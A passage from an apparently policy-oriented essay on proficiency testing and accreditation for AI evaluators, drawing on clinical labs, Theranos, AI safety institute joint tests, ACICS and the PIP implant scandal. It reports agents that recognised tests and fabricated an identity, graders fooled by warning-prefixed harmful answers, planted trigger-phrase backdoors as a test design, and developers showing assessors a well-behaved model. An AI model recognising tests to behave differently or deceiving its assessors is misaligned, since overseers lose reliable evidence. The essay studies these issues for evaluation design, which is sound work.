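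It is harder to show that the tests themselves improve anyone's work. Scores in the genetics program were higher in more recent rounds, perhaps because laboratories learned from their mistakes, but better instruments or the departure of poor laboratories could produce the same trend. *Five-Year Experience of the Groupe de Recherche Action en Santé* follows a single laboratory in Burkina Faso that kept its scores high for five years, and credits the tests with making its technicians better at diagnosing malaria parasites. Ibrahim, Dosoo and colleagues (2012), in *Good Clinical Laboratory Practices Improved Proficiency Testing Performance at Clinical Trials Centers*, looked for the causes of failed tests at research laboratories in Ghana and Burkina Faso. They found that scores rose after the laboratories improved their general practice, so the improvement came from those changes rather than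 from the tests.

None of these studies compares laboratories that took the tests with similar laboratories that didn't. A laboratory can also raise its score by taking unusual care with the samples it knows are tests, without improving its work on patients' samples.

### Theranos and the choice of machine

A CDC document on the rules gives the example of a laboratory that measures cholesterol by three methods and takes the proficiency test with only its primary one. If it loses its certificate for cholesterol, it may not use any of the three, but if it passes, nobody outside the laboratory has checked the other two. A laboratory with several sites under one certificate can also alternate the test rounds between them, so the site that passed may not be the one that tests a particular patient.

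Theranos, a start-up that promised to run blood tests from a finger prick, had both conventional analyzers and its own device, the Edison. Press reports alleged that it reported proficiency results from the conventional machines while it tested patients on the Edison. In a statement about its federal inspection, Theranos stressed that CMS had made no finding on an allegation of proficiency-testing "cheating". The lack of a finding does not rule out the reported practice, because a laboratory could do this without breaking the primary-method rule if its conventional machines counted as its primary method.

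The Verge (2015) reported that Theranos checked its technology by running its own blood samples on two machines in its own laboratory, with no outside verification. The company said that no other tests were comparable. Some samples do give meaningful comparisons only between identical instruments, but an expert told The Verge that other kinds of sample work across manufacturers, so Theranos could have chosen a more open method.

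Federal inspectors found the problems in Theranos's internal records. According to Qmed (2016), the company's technology failed 29% of its quality-control checks in October 2014. In nine samples tested for vitamin D, Theranos's results differed from those of conventional machines by 21% to 130%. Huddleston (2016) reported that the company voided every Edison result from 2014 and 2015. CMS also complained in its sanctions letter that Theranos's procedure for ungraded proficiency results didn't explain how to investigate them or who had to sign off.

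AI evaluators have even more freedom to choose their equipment. A company could put its best engineers on the proficiency test for a month and then run a basic automated script on its customers' models. An organizer could make this harder by requiring evaluators to use the same staff, software and computing budget as they do for customers, asking for logs, and separately testing each method the evaluator sells.

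### Scoring an evaluator

CLIA's pass marks count acceptable answers. ISO 13528, the international standard for the statistics of proficiency testing, also describes a score that shows how far off a result is:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread that the organizer allows among competent laboratories. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 is a failure. If competent laboratories' results follow a bell curve with that spread, about 5% of them will get at least a warning by chance, and about 0.3% will fail.

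Suppose several evaluators test the same AI agent on a set of office tasks. The reference success rate is 40%, σ is 5 percentage points, and one evaluator reports 52%. That evaluator's score is (52 − 40) / 5 = 2.4, which counts as a warning.

If the evaluator used only 100 tasks, the warning doesn't mean much. With independent tasks, chance alone gives a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 points, which is nearly as large as the spread the organizer allowed for all causes combined. An organizer who allowed for both would divide by √(5² + 4.9²), or about 7.0, and the score would fall to 1.7.

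A better solution is to use enough tasks that chance error hardly matters. A chance error of at most 0.3σ, here 1.5 points, widens the total spread by only about 4%. Keeping the error within that limit takes 0.24 / 0.015², or about 1,070 tasks.

The organizer may not have to write that many tasks. If all the evaluators use the same tasks, the difficulty is the same for everyone, and their results differ by chance only because the agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Eleven attempts at each of 100 tasks would then be enough. That's still a lot of computing when an agent works on each task for hours, and a small evaluator might not be able to afford it three times a year.

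### What happened when AI institutes ran the same tests

Government bodies have run a series of exercises that are the closest thing AI has had to a proficiency test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change of name as a new focus on measurement.

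For the pilot, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Singapore first got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams compared code and transcripts and found that their software extracted the model's final answers differently and that they had set different limits on how long it could reason. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

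Another gap, which did not come from a bug, appeared on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. The US got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time refining detailed instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. The American and British teams reported uncertainties of 0.4 points or less, so luck explains almost none of the 9.4-point difference between them. Competent government teams therefore got different scores for the same model on the same questions, even though these tests are much easier than the ones that matter for safety.

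*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next exercise, in which institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore ran the full set, and Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts in slightly different computing environments, so the exercise is more useful for comparing graders than institutes. A third AI model and human speakers of the language both judged each response. The AI judge and the human judges disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Often the AI judge had accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave harmful information.

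Then the institutes moved on to agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of fraud and data leaks in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. The same countries and the EU took part. Two AI judges disagreed with the human graders on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The human graders also disagreed with each other. Some thought an agent could send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it, and others didn't. Some marked a case "not applicable" where others forced a pass or a fail.

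The UK, EU and Australian institutes also tested two openly available models on 119 hacking exercises. They agreed on a common setup, then changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on one set of exercises by about 39% but had little effect on the other's. A keyword search also found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one exercise, four out of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py". An evaluator that missed this error would have wrongly attributed those failures to the model's limited ability.

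Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller exercise on whether agents leak data during ordinary work. Singapore AISI (2026) again warns that graders can disagree about a task and its context.

These exercises were for learning, and no institute could fail one. In the pilot, the teams met weekly, shared their outputs and corrected their scores, which was the right way to find the bugs. In a proficiency test, each evaluator would have to submit its result before seeing anyone else's, so Singapore's original 89.9% would have been its final score.

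### No agreed right answer

For a new medical test without an established reference, the organizer can use the average result of a large group of laboratories, as *Evaluation and Recommendations on Good Clinical Laboratory Practice Guidelines* recommends. The same method would work poorly for a small group of AI evaluators, as the pilot shows. The three SQuAD scores average 77.8, so Singapore, at 77.5, would look almost perfect just because its score was in the middle. On GSM8K, Singapore's bug would have pulled the average down by about two points and made the other two institutes look slightly too generous.

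More participants would reduce the effect of stray errors, but they wouldn't settle what the evaluators should measure. The z-score penalizes a result that is too high as much as one that is too low. In AI, a high score may come from the best evaluator, because a model often has abilities that appear only with the right prompts and tools. The evaluator that reported 52% in the example above may have found abilities that the others missed. If the purpose is to learn whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a regulator needs the 52% figure, and the 40% consensus is dangerously low. An organizer could fix the prompts and tools in advance, which would test whether evaluators can follow a procedure. Or it could ask for the highest score they can honestly obtain and penalize only those that fall well short. I expect frontier evaluators to need both kinds of test.

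The sample also has to stay the same. An organizer can send out a blood sample in identical vials, but companies update the AI models they host. Even a model with fixed weights can behave differently from one host to another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives guidance for third-party evaluators, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that faulty settings can weaken a model in ways that are hard to see in the overall score. The organizer would probably have to host one frozen copy of the model and give every evaluator access to it.

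The same guidance advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. This helps find bugs, but in a proficiency test it would let evaluators look up the answer. Evaluators who stop looking for errors once they match the developer will also tend to confirm the developer's claims. The test should therefore use a model and tasks with no published scores.

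Some models also notice that they are being tested. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that created a fake identity and applied for a Social Security number with it, while remarking that such "simulations" call for responsible use. They counted at least seven such cases across the two models in English alone. Two evaluators could get different behavior from the same model if one used a realistic test environment and the other an obviously artificial one, and both could report correctly what they saw. According to the network's guidance, a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so reading the transcripts won't always reveal why the results differ.

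The guidance covers automated tests of models but not tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave, which together make up much of what customers want from an outside evaluator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, but did not agree on how to test whole AI systems or how flexible a standard report should be.

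Audits are harder still, because auditors produce judgments. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that more than half of the documents it covered didn't specify who the auditor was, and that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Even a simple legal question can have more than one right answer. In the multilingual exercise, a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was supposed to test whether models would help violate copyright, but the Canadian graders pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

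Medicine does test some judgments, though. The CLIA rules require everyone who reads Pap smears, the slides used to screen for cervical cancer, to take an individual test each year. They have two hours to read ten slides and need 90% to pass. Those who fail take another ten-slide test. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain them and have someone reexamine their slides until they pass a 20-slide test. If they fail that too, they must stop reading slides and complete at least 35 hours of further education before trying again. The organizer can test their interpretations because it already knows what each slide shows.

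### Planted flaws and blind repeat audits

For AI, a test organizer can know the correct answer by planting a flaw. It could take an AI customer service agent and train some copies to reveal a customer's address whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Evaluators would receive ten flawed copies and ten clean ones, without knowing how many of each there were. The organizer would score evaluators on the share of flawed copies they identified and the number of clean copies they wrongly flagged. Without the clean copies, an evaluator that called everything unsafe would get a perfect score.

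*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a small-scale version of this for a checking tool. The tool's provider ran 2,940 evaluations on 60 cases with four families of planted fault, and worked out how large a fault had to be for the tool to detect it. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean controls, which is encouraging, but a tool with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5% would also raise none about one time in twenty. The provider was also testing its own product, although outsiders can rerun a sample of the checks. The paper cautions that the study did not measure audits of AI agents or include prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that an agent reads.

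Planted flaws would also work for document reviews. An organizer could prepare a file on a fictional AI product, leave one serious hazard out of the risk assessment, and include a test log that contradicts the summary. Reviewers like those who assess products against UL 3115 could then take the test individually, as Pap smear readers do. The test would show whether they notice gaps and contradictions.

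Small samples are a problem here too. An evaluator that finds eight of ten planted flaws could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. More fundamentally, people can plant only flaws they have thought of. Evaluators may get good at finding the kinds of flaws the organizer usually plants but remain poor at finding those that arise on their own, so the organizer would need to keep inventing new flaws and include some from real incidents.

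Blind repeat audits avoid that limit by using real cases. A second evaluator repeats a random sample of the first one's audits without seeing its conclusions. The first evaluator doesn't know in advance which audits will be repeated, so it can't save its best work for those. Regulators have used a similar check on pollution auditors. An AI developer would have to give access twice and preserve the exact version the first evaluator examined, which it's unlikely to do unless a law or contract requires it.

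Agreement between two auditors does not prove that either did a good audit. If each passes 90% of systems at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Two diligent auditors can also miss the same flaw because they use the same public benchmark. Repeat audits are better at exposing carelessness and favoritism, while planted flaws are better at showing what an evaluator can find, so a regulator that can afford both should use both.

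AI evaluators could start proficiency testing before any regulator acts. *Lessons learned* describes a medical laboratory that had developed a test for which no official proficiency program existed. The laboratory exchanged 35 quality-control and patient samples with the University of Washington Medical Center, and the two compared results. The medical center ran the same kind of test, but with mostly different chemicals and a different instrument. Two AI evaluators could do much the same. Each could plant flaws in a few models and send them to the other.

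## Who accredits the accreditors

Two AI evaluators that send each other flawed models to test will learn where their own methods are weak, but a bank that wants to hire one of them must rely on their own account of the results. In an older industry, the bank could ask whether an accreditation body had examined the evaluator. Accreditation bodies usually inspect one another under a worldwide agreement, and some have begun to accredit organizations that audit AI companies.

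### Examining a certifier

A certifier that wants to audit how companies manage their AI applies to an accreditation body for accreditation limited to that work. Under ISO/IEC 17011, ISO's standard for accreditation bodies, the accreditation body first checks that it has people who can judge the application. Its assessors then read the certifier's documents, such as its audit procedures, conflict-of-interest rules and auditors' qualifications. ANAB, the American body that accredited UL Solutions, did this with the accounting firm Sensiba, which now certifies companies' management of AI, and also looked at how the firm carried out its procedures.

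Good paperwork can hide bad audits, so assessors also watch the certifier's auditors audit a real client. This is called witnessing. When assessing a laboratory, they watch a technician run a test. Witnessing shows whether an auditor asks for evidence or just accepts the client's assurances. But the certifier knows the assessors are coming and can send its best auditor, much as a medical laboratory can take unusual care with a sample it knows is a proficiency test.

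After accrediting a certifier, the accreditation body keeps checking its work and can narrow, suspend or withdraw the accreditation. ANAB's public record for management-system certifiers lists eight suspensions from 2022 to 2025. It labels six "voluntary" and attributes one to financial reasons, one to the conflict in Ukraine and none to bad auditing. ANAB may catch bad audits early and make certifiers correct them, and a certifier in trouble may request a suspension before ANAB imposes one. Either way, buyers can't use the list to identify certifiers that do poor work.

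ISO/IEC 17011 bars an accreditation body from selling testing, certification or advice. A body that sold these services might have to judge its own competitors, or a laboratory that had followed its advice. Accreditation bodies still have paying clients, because certifiers pay for their own accreditation. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the AI program in its fee schedule. Accreditation bodies are therefore under some of the same pressure as the certifiers they check.

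Certifiers also have some part in setting the rules for accreditation bodies. ISO's committee on conformity assessment prepared ISO/IEC 17011 with a European committee whose secretariat was at BSI, the British standards body that also sells certification. A secretariat organizes the work but doesn't decide the text, and national standards bodies voted on the result. Still, BSI helped run the drafting of the standard that governs the accreditation bodies that assess it.

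### How accreditation bodies inspect each other

An accreditation body that wants other countries to accept its work has to let its peers examine it. The joint rules of the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (IAF/ILAC, 2025) set out the process. The body assesses itself in writing and hands over its documents at least three months before the visit. A team from other accreditation bodies then visits for about a week, reads a sample of files, and checks, among other things, whether the body chose assessors who knew the field they were judging.

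The team also watches those assessors at work. When they assess a certifier, the team normally watches only the part done in the certifier's office, so it may never see anyone audit a company. Afterward a separate group reviews the team's report, and a committee under the agreement makes the decision. The evaluation repeats every four years, with mostly different people. If serious problems remain, the committee can suspend the body for up to six months or expel it, and it can stop the body from putting the agreement's mark on new accreditations.

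In Europe, 44 accreditation bodies take part in peer evaluation. According to European Cooperation for Accreditation's *MLA Report 2025* (2026), peers carried out 17 evaluations in 2025, which took 1,123 person-days and found 106 nonconformities, or about six per evaluation. They suspended no accreditation body that year or in the three years before. The one suspension in 2021 was evidently that of Ukraine's body, and it covered only the accreditation of inspection bodies, according to ILAC's *Signatory Status of NAAU, Ukraine Suspended*. In the Americas, ILAC's *Signatory status of OGA, Guatemala re-instated* reports that Guatemala's body lost its signatory status in March 2023 and regained it by May 30.

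Evaluators find six nonconformities per visit, so they do seem to look for problems. The rarity of suspensions is harder to interpret. An accreditation body has a strong reason to fix problems before it is suspended, because a suspension would disrupt every laboratory and certifier that depends on it. But peers also have a reason to be lenient. Each accreditation body must supply its share of evaluators, so those who write a harsh report this year can expect staff from the body they criticized to evaluate their own body later. Signatories to the agreement also vote on one another's status. In 2025, Italy's accreditation body underwent an extraordinary evaluation while one of its staff was vice chair of the council that takes these votes. The international rules exclude an evaluated body's staff from the decision about it, but the council has few members, and they work together for years.

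Outsiders can't judge for themselves, because the full reports are confidential. Even the accreditation body that a report is about needs permission to show it to a regulator. European Cooperation for Accreditation does publish the decisions, and in all 13 that it lists for 2025, the body remained a signatory. A regulator would learn much more from a summary of what the evaluators found wrong and how long each problem took to fix.

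Until recently there were two global agreements, ILAC's for laboratories and inspection and the IAF's for certification. According to the Spanish accreditation body ENAC, the two associations decided in 2019 to merge, and the new organization's first members included 156 accreditation bodies. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, or Global ACI, took over on January 1, 2026, with a single agreement under which each member accepts the others' accreditations, so Brazil should treat a Dutch accreditation as equivalent to its own.

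The merger simplified the system but did not add an outside evaluator at the top. Regional groups, such as the European one, still run most of the peer evaluations, and other regions evaluate the regional groups. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* lists the European group's next evaluation for July 2026. The evaluators at that level are also staff of accreditation bodies, so oversight of a laboratory ultimately depends on accreditation bodies evaluating one another.

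### One accreditation body or several

EU law gives certifiers almost no choice of accreditation body. *Chapter II Accreditation* of EU Regulation 765/2008 requires each member state to appoint a single body, which must be non-profit and carry out accreditation as a public authority activity. It may not compete with certifiers or with other countries' accreditation bodies, own shares in a certifier, or have any other financial or managerial interest in one. A French laboratory must normally apply to COFRAC, the French body, whatever COFRAC charges.

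The European Commission's *Activities of accreditation bodies that are not accreditation* (2014) explains the ban on competition. The Commission feared that certifiers would shop around and create a "market for accreditation". It regards accreditation as the last level of control, so no later check would catch an unfit certifier that a lenient accreditation body had accredited.

Several accreditors compete in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, runs NVLAP, which accredits laboratories. ANAB, which accredits both laboratories and certifiers, belongs to ANSI, the private organization that coordinates American standards. Others include the International Accreditation Service. A laboratory that finds one accreditor too strict can try another. All of them follow ISO/IEC 17011, and peers evaluate those that have joined the global agreement,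 which limits how lenient they can be. A government agency can also approve laboratories itself, as OSHA does for those that test workplace equipment.

ANSI's ownership of ANAB doesn't break the ban in ISO/IEC 17011, because ANSI does not test or certify. But ANSI sells copies of standards, so it has an interest in how widely companies use them. An article on ANSI's blog called the potential influence of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard that ANAB's program covers, "limitless", and then advertised the program. In Canada, a single government corporation, the Standards Council of Canada, represents the country at ISO and accredits certifiers.

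On the evidence here, the American market was not clearly faster than others to take up AI, even though competition ought to make accreditation bodies quicker to enter new fields. ANSI reports that ANAB opened its AI program in January 2024, weeks after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, and that 15 certifiers applied early on. Bodies with little competition also moved quickly. The Dutch body, RvA, accredited the certification company DNV, which describes itself as one of the first in the world to be accredited for AI. The Canadian council started a pilot before the standard was final.

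A monopoly has a different weakness, because every accredited evaluator in the country has to follow any mistake the accreditation body makes about what a good AI evaluation looks like. EU law partly addresses this by letting a certifier apply abroad if its national body doesn't offer the accreditation it needs or hasn't passed peer evaluation for it, but not just because that body is expensive or slow. States must also provide a way to appeal. The British version of *Chapter II Accreditation* goes further by letting a minister replace the national body if it doesn't do its job.

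The monopoly has not kept everyone within the rules, either. The European Commission complained in the same 2014 note that some national bodies were assessing organizations outside the full accreditation process, sometimes at the request of public authorities. Peer evaluators never saw that work. Private companies also got around the ban on competition. The Commission's *‘Non-national accreditation bodies’ that claim to provide accreditation* describes firms that used variants of the ISO standards and claimed that the regulation therefore didn't apply to them.

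I think competition between accreditation bodies to be lenient is the greater danger for AI at present. Buyers who struggle to compare evaluators are even less likely to notice differences between the bodies that accredit those evaluators. The British government's CDEI warned in 2023 of a race to the bottom in certification, which would also damage trust in the certifiers that do good work. But it warned too against accreditation requirements so strict that they keep out start-ups with better methods. A single accreditation body would be more likely to make that mistake for a whole country.

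### ACICS, the accreditor that the government removed twice

American colleges show how hard it can be to get rid of a bad accreditor. Students can get federal grants and loans only if their college is accredited by an organization that the Department of Education recognizes. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) was one such organization. It depended on fees from the colleges it accredited, so expelling a large chain would have cost it money. Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute kept their ACICS accreditation despite widespread findings of fraud and dismal graduation rates, according to BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS*. Corinthian collapsed in 2015 and ITT in 2016, according to Bloomberg Government's *Accreditor of Defunct Colleges Draws Closer to Biden Termination*.

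In 2016 the U.S. Department of Education's advisory committee voted 10–3 to revoke ACICS's recognition. According to a later department decision, the committee had found ACICS noncompliant with 21 criteria. The Secretary of Education withdrew recognition that December. ACICS sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge sent the decision back to the department.

According to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General, staff had warned senior officials that there would not be enough time to read everything they had asked ACICS to submit, but the officials went ahead anyway. A new secretary, Betsy DeVos, then reinstated ACICS. She did not involve the department's accreditation staff or the advisory committee in her review, though the inspector general concluded that the rules allowed this.

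In January 2021 the staff tried again to end ACICS's recognition, this time drawing on four inquiries that had found twelve areas of noncompliance with seven criteria (U.S. Department of Education, 2021). One inquiry was about Reagan National University, apparently the school that the advocacy group Student Defense (2022) meant when it said that ACICS had accredited a school that "didn't even exist". ACICS appealed, and the department made its final decision to end recognition on August 19, 2022, almost six years after its first. ACICS (2022) maintained that it had substantially complied with any reasonable reading of the criteria, but it dissolved itself without appealing further.

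By then ACICS, which had once accredited hundreds of schools, accredited 27, with 3,800 students, according to the department's figures in Ferguson (2022). Those schools had another 18 months to find a new accreditor. The case shows that government recognition did not cancel out the incentive to retain paying members. It doesn't show how much of ACICS's leniency came from the fees, because the department never had to prove why ACICS was lenient.

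The delay came partly from the size of the penalty. Removing an accreditor threatens every college that relies on it, including good ones, and the accreditor will fight to survive. An AI regulator would have the same problem if one accreditation body accredited most evaluators. It could prepare by writing smaller penalties into the rules, such as suspending an accreditation body for one kind of evaluation, and by deciding in advance who would take over its clients. It would also need enough staff to read the evidence before acting.

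### What an accredited AI certificate covers

Accreditation has reached AI through the certification of management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages its AI. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), written for the Canadian council, explains that the standard does not assess individual tools. It requires policies, assigned roles, risk controls and continual improvement, and it applies to AI that a company buys as well as AI that it builds. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, adding to the general standard for all management system certifiers.

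Several certifiers now have accreditation for this work:

- Schellman, a compliance firm in Florida, was the first that ANAB accredited, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.
- DEKRA followed in November 2025, as it announced in DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), and DQS (2026) in February 2026.
- BSI (2026) added ANAB's accreditation in March 2026 to those it had from the British and Dutch bodies. Since mutual recognition is supposed to make one accreditation enough, BSI presumably wanted three because customers look for a name they know.
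- MHM Advisory was the first in Canada. The Canadian council accredited it while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, on the strength of the pilot, and then moved it to the final text.

These are mostly certification and accounting firms. Their accreditation does not cover testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, which a separate group of specialists does.

An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 can check that a company selling an AI system for ranking job applicants has put someone in charge of the risk of bias, assesses that risk and keeps records of its response. The company could pass all these checks with a system that still ranks women too low. To find that out, someone would have to run the system on suitable applications and compare how it ranks men and women.

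Even as a check on processes, the standard leaves much to the auditor. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance or know it well. Some complained that the standard often requires only that a process exist. One auditor said a company could meet certain criteria by doing very little or an enormous amount. Others thought two auditors in the same industry could apply the standard differently. Accreditation can confirm that an auditor followed the standard, but it can't make the standard more demanding.

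The same is true at every level above. Schellman checks how its client manages AI, ANAB checks how Schellman runs its audits, and peers check how ANAB runs its accreditations. All of them could do their work very well without anyone testing the model. Certifiers don't always make that clear in their publicity. In its announcement, for instance, DEKRA speaks of helping customers demonstrate "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI from design through deployment". Many people are ready to believe it, since 53% of respondents in a British survey cited by Groves and colleagues wrongly thought AI tools needed certification before they could be sold.

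A certificate for a management system has one advantage over a test result, because a model update can make the test result outdated while the company's procedures for testing each new version can stay the same. Good procedures should also prevent some failures, though Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought the connection was weak when a company could comply superficially.

The Canadian pilot audited organizations in one part and reviewed AI products and services directly in another, to see how a company's controls matched the evidence about its products. The lesson Sartoretto reports is that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that riskier uses need an additional scheme, as food safety has, with criteria an auditor can test. For the hiring system, such a scheme might limit how far the scores of equally qualified men and women may differ and specify how many applications the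 auditor must test.

### Accrediting firms or certifying people

Another approach is to examine individual auditors. Groves and colleagues list several organizations that train or certify them, including BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Accreditation bodies can check these programs too. TRECCERT, which certifies professionals, announced that ANAB had accredited its certificates for lead auditors and lead implementers of ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB did so under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people.

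A personal certificate shows that someone had certain knowledge on the day of the exam. The holder keeps it when changing employers, and it may help a start-up with three good auditors compete with a large firm. But it doesn't assess the employer. A skilled auditor may work for a firm that gets half its income from one AI developer, or that allows two days for an audit that needs two weeks. An accreditation body that examines the firm can look into its finances, staffing and conflicts of interest, but may overlook a weak auditor if the firm has good procedures.

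Almost everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed saw some benefit in certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organization. Experienced evaluators may see no reason to take an exam, and if enough of them skip it, a certificate could become a sign that its holder is new to the field. Exams on AI also go out of date quickly. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialties, so that someone who audits hiring software need not qualify in testing chatbots. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against certified auditors who break professional norms, much as US financial auditors answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

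Some AI evaluation, such as reading an agent's transcripts for signs of deception, depends on individual judgment as much as reading Pap smears does. A practical test with planted flaws would reveal more about these evaluators' skill than a written exam, though someone should still examine their firm.

### Where the checking can stop

Adding another level of accreditation doesn't solve the problem, because someone can always ask who checks the new level. The chain has to end with someone whose authority doesn't depend on accreditation.

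In the present global system, accreditation bodies evaluate one another, with no higher body above them. Peers understand the work better than any outsider and would probably notice a colleague who did not know how to assess a laboratory. They are less suited to dealing with a fault they all share. If every accreditation body accepts shallow audits of AI management, peer evaluators will see the same practice everywhere and count it as consistency.

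The chain of accreditors can end with customers if they find out when an evaluator was wrong. A factory that buys faulty measurements from a laboratory may soon notice that its parts don't fit. Buyers of AI certificates get little feedback of this kind. In Sartoretto's account, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited certifiers. Presumably these sell because some customers can't tell them from accredited ones or don't care.

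Courts can force an accreditor or a regulator to follow the law. In the ACICS case, the judge made the department consider evidence it had passed over. That protected ACICS from a hasty decision, and similar court review might protect an honest AI evaluator from a hostile regulator. But the court didn't inspect any colleges, and its ruling led to four more years of recognition for an accreditor that the department eventually removed permanently.

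The chain of accreditors can end with a government because governments can withdraw benefits such as student aid or permission to sell a product. In the EU, member states must monitor their accreditation bodies, and the Commission oversees the peer evaluation system. Government control also exposes recognition decisions to politics. ACICS lost its recognition under one administration, regained it under the next and lost it again under a third. Publishing the criteria and evidence would at least make such reversals harder to justify.

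Regulators can also hand the question back to the peers, perhaps without noticing. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers them a model clause for accepting certificates and test results from anyone accredited by a member of its agreement, for the relevant standard and scope. An AI regulator could quickly copy the clause into a rule and save years of work. It should also keep the power to reject an accredited evaluator whose findings turn out to be wrong, and have enough staff to detect wrong findings.

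## European notified bodies and the liability of testers

People harmed by an assessor's mistake may want compensation as well as a stricter regulator. European courts have spent more than a decade considering whether assessors owe it because of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. From 1997 to 2010 its assessor was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. Under EU law, the manufacturer chose and paid a notified body to assess its quality system and design. Once that body had approved them, the manufacturer could put the CE mark on its implants and sell them throughout the EU without approval from a government agency.

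### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system and reviewed the documents describing the implant's design. It never tested an implant, and its *PIP breast implants* (2023) maintains that EU rules for this kind of device required only the audit and document review. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years they didn't inspect its business records or order an inspection of the implants.

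The announcements gave PIP time to prepare. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, describes the deception in *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020). Before each visit, PIP switched production to the approved silicone and hid every sign of the industrial kind. It did the same before inspections by the French authorities, so government inspectors did no better than private ones.

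PIP found it harder to disguise how much silicone it bought. A factory that uses an approved gel has to buy enough of it for all the implants it makes. According to *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, the documents that the auditors could see showed purchases of the approved gel that were too small for PIP's production, and no purchases in 2004. An auditor could have noticed this by multiplying the gel in one implant by the number of implants PIP made and comparing the result with the purchases.

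The fraud came out in March 2010, when the French medicines agency inspected PIP. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that PIP's implants were rupturing at an abnormal rate and that the company had filled them with a homemade gel to save money. TÜV Rheinland then suspended PIP's certificates and later withdrew them. A criminal court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud and recognized TÜV Rheinland as one of the victims. Being a victim did not rule out that TÜV Rheinland had been careless, which was the issue in the civil cases.

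An AI developer could deceive its assessor as PIP did, by showing it a well-behaved version of a model and selling a different one. Better documents wouldn't help the assessor much, because PIP's documents on the approved gel were complete. The assessor would need something the developer can't easily stage, such as access through an ordinary customer account, to compare what customers get with what it examined.

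### *Schmitt* and the duty to be alert

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was using the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second held, among other things, that announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious. The Bundesgerichtshof then asked the EU court what a notified body's duties were.

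The EU court answered in February 2017, applying the Medical Devices Directive of 1993. It held that notified bodies could make unannounced visits, examine devices and read business records, but had no general duty to do so. However, a notified body that has evidence that a device may not comply must do everything necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court called this "a duty to be alert".

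The court also said that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but it left each country's law to determine whether patients could sue them, because the directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance but didn't specify who could claim against them. The trade publication Medtech Insight wrote in *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* that the judgment raised more questions than it answered.

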